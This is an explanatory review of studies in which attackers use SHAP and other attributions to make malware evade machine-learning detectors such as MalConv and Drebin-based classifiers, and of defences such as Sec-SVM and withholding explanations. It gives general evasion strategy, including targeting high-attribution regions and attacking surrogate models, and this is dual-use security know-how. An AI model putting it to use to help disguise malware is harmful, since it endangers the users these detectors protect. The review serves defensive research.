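Sun and colleagues report that their SHAP-guided attack bypassed 36.7 of the 60 engines, but 26.3 had already missed the unaltered malware, so the attack defeated about ten more. An attack guided by simple counting defeated about six, four fewer. Rebuilding an app can itself disrupt an engine's signature matching, so the difference between the two strategies is more informative than the total drop in detections.

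How well attacks transferred between the researchers' own detectors depended on which detector was used to design the samples. Samples designed with LightGBM or a random forest had detection rates of 0% to 46% across three detectors, but the random forest caught 84% of those designed with a linear support vector machine (SVM). Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to overlap, since an attack transfers better when both detectors have high AMM values for the same features. They found one exception, in which the attacker couldn't alter 26 of the 75 chosen features.

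Defenders can use the ranking too. When Sun and colleagues retrained LightGBM without the 220 features with the highest AMM, it caught 78% of a set of altered samples, while the original caught fewer than 15%. Detection of unaltered malware fell by seven percentage points to 88%. But they had designed these samples with a different measure of importance, and no attacker computed new attributions for the retrained detector. Watching what a program does when it runs may be a more dependable defence, because the code added in this study never executes and so doesn't hide the malicious behaviour.

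### Large attributions mark sensitive regions

In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors*, Aryal, Gupta and colleagues studied MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. They summed the SHAP values of the bytes in each region of the program and measured how often changing that region led to evasion.

The size of the attributions was a good guide to which regions the attacker should change, but their sign was not. Regions that counted towards "benign" were about as useful to the attacker as those that counted towards "malicious". The attack can replace the bytes with whatever lowers the score, so it benefits from any region to which the network responds strongly. Aryal and colleagues compared blocks of equal length within four kinds of section. Changing the block with the smallest attributions led to evasion in 10% to 19% of cases,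 compared with 36% to 57% for the block with the largest.

Changing the most effective region, part of the file's header, gave an evasion rate of 75% but damages the file. An attacker therefore can't always use a region with a high attribution. The study also found that attributions averaged over 500 files did not match those of individual files, because the same region can differ in size and position between files. An attacker would need an explanation for each file, whereas for Drebin's named features one ranking served for all apps.

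The attacker in this experiment had full access to MalConv and used its gradients to choose the new bytes. The comparison with low-attribution blocks doesn't show whether SHAP finds better locations than the gradients would. SHAP may add more when gradients are missing or misleading. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) compared a SHAP-guided attack on image models with FGSM and found the SHAP-guided attack more robust, particularly when the model's gradients are hidden. Tree-based malware detectors also lack useful gradients, but the study did not test them.

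### Do even attributions mean a robust detector?

If a detector relies on a few features, an attacker may need to change only a few. Melis and colleagues therefore asked whether evenly spread attributions indicate a detector that is hard to evade. One of their measures sorts the m attributions by absolute size and calculates F(k), the share of the total held by the largest k. The evenness is

E = 2/(m − 1) × [ m − Σ F(k) ]

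with the sum running from k = 1 to m. It is 1 if all attributions have the same size and 0 if only one is nonzero. The Drebin example with attributions of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 has shares of 0.5, 0.83 and 1, so its evenness is 0.67.

The study tested five classifiers on the original Drebin apps and on Tesseract, a collection of apps from 2014 to 2016. One of them, Sec-SVM, limits the size of every weight so that no feature dominates. On average, an attacker had to add more than 20 features to evade it, but it detected slightly less unaltered malware than the others. The table shows how the evenness of Integrated Gradients attributions correlates with robustness across malware samples.

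| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Melis and colleagues describe the connection as strong. That is fair for the nonlinear SVM, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only 3% of the variance. Their examples also include an exception. Sec-SVM's attributions were more even for one malware sample than for another (0.73 versus 0.63), but the attacker needed fewer additions for the first (31 versus 39).

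Evenness can mislead because it describes the features an app has, while the attacker adds features the app lacks. Suppose an app has three features with a weight of 0.8 each, so its score is 2.4 and its evenness is 1. If the detection threshold is 1.0 and some absent feature has a weight of −2, adding that one feature lowers the score to 0.4 and the app evades detection. Sec-SVM prevents this by limiting all weights, including those of absent features. Evenness may be a useful sign of such training, but the protection comes from the limits on the weights.

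All of these results use gradient-based attributions. For the four linear classifiers, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as the Shapley value with that baseline, so the finding carries over to Shapley values. For nonlinear detectors, other removal rules and LIME's usual settings, it is only a hypothesis. Evenly spread attributions would also be harder for analysts to summarize. Under Sec-SVM, the ten largest attributions for one app made up only about 35% of the total, so a short list leaves out most of the explanation.

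### Publishing or withholding explanations

How much an explanation reveals to an attacker depends on what the attacker can already see. KernelSHAP and LIME need only the detector's scores, so attackers who can query the scores freely can compute the attributions themselves, and publishing them mainly saves queries. For a linear detector and an app with 60 features, one explanation with a zero baseline reveals the same 60 weights as 61 score queries.

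If a product otherwise returns only verdicts, publishing explanations reveals much more. A verdict shows only which side of the threshold the score is on, but the efficiency property means that SHAP values and the baseline score add up to the exact score.

Under the marginal and conditional removal rules, but not with a zero baseline, an attacker can also see from the toy file's explanation that c is missing. Hiding the signs of the attributions would protect little if other detectors behave like MalConv, where their magnitudes were enough to find the sensitive regions.

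Withholding explanations gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a detector on public data and explain that one instead. Explanations of a LightGBM model, for example, guided attacks that worked against other detectors whose explanations the attacker never saw. None of these studies gave two attackers the same number of queries and showed explanations to only one of them, so the additional risk from publishing explanations is unknown.

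Few studies have tested whether explanations improve analysts' decisions, so it is also hard to measure how much analysts lose without them. But without explanations, an analyst can't see that an alert rests on an irrelevant feature, and designers lose a way to find the weaknesses that an attacker might find with a copy of the classifier. A security team can avoid most of these losses by showing explanations to the people who handle its alerts and only verdicts to outsiders who submit files. A vendor has less control, because an attacker can buy the product and read the same explanations as any other customer.
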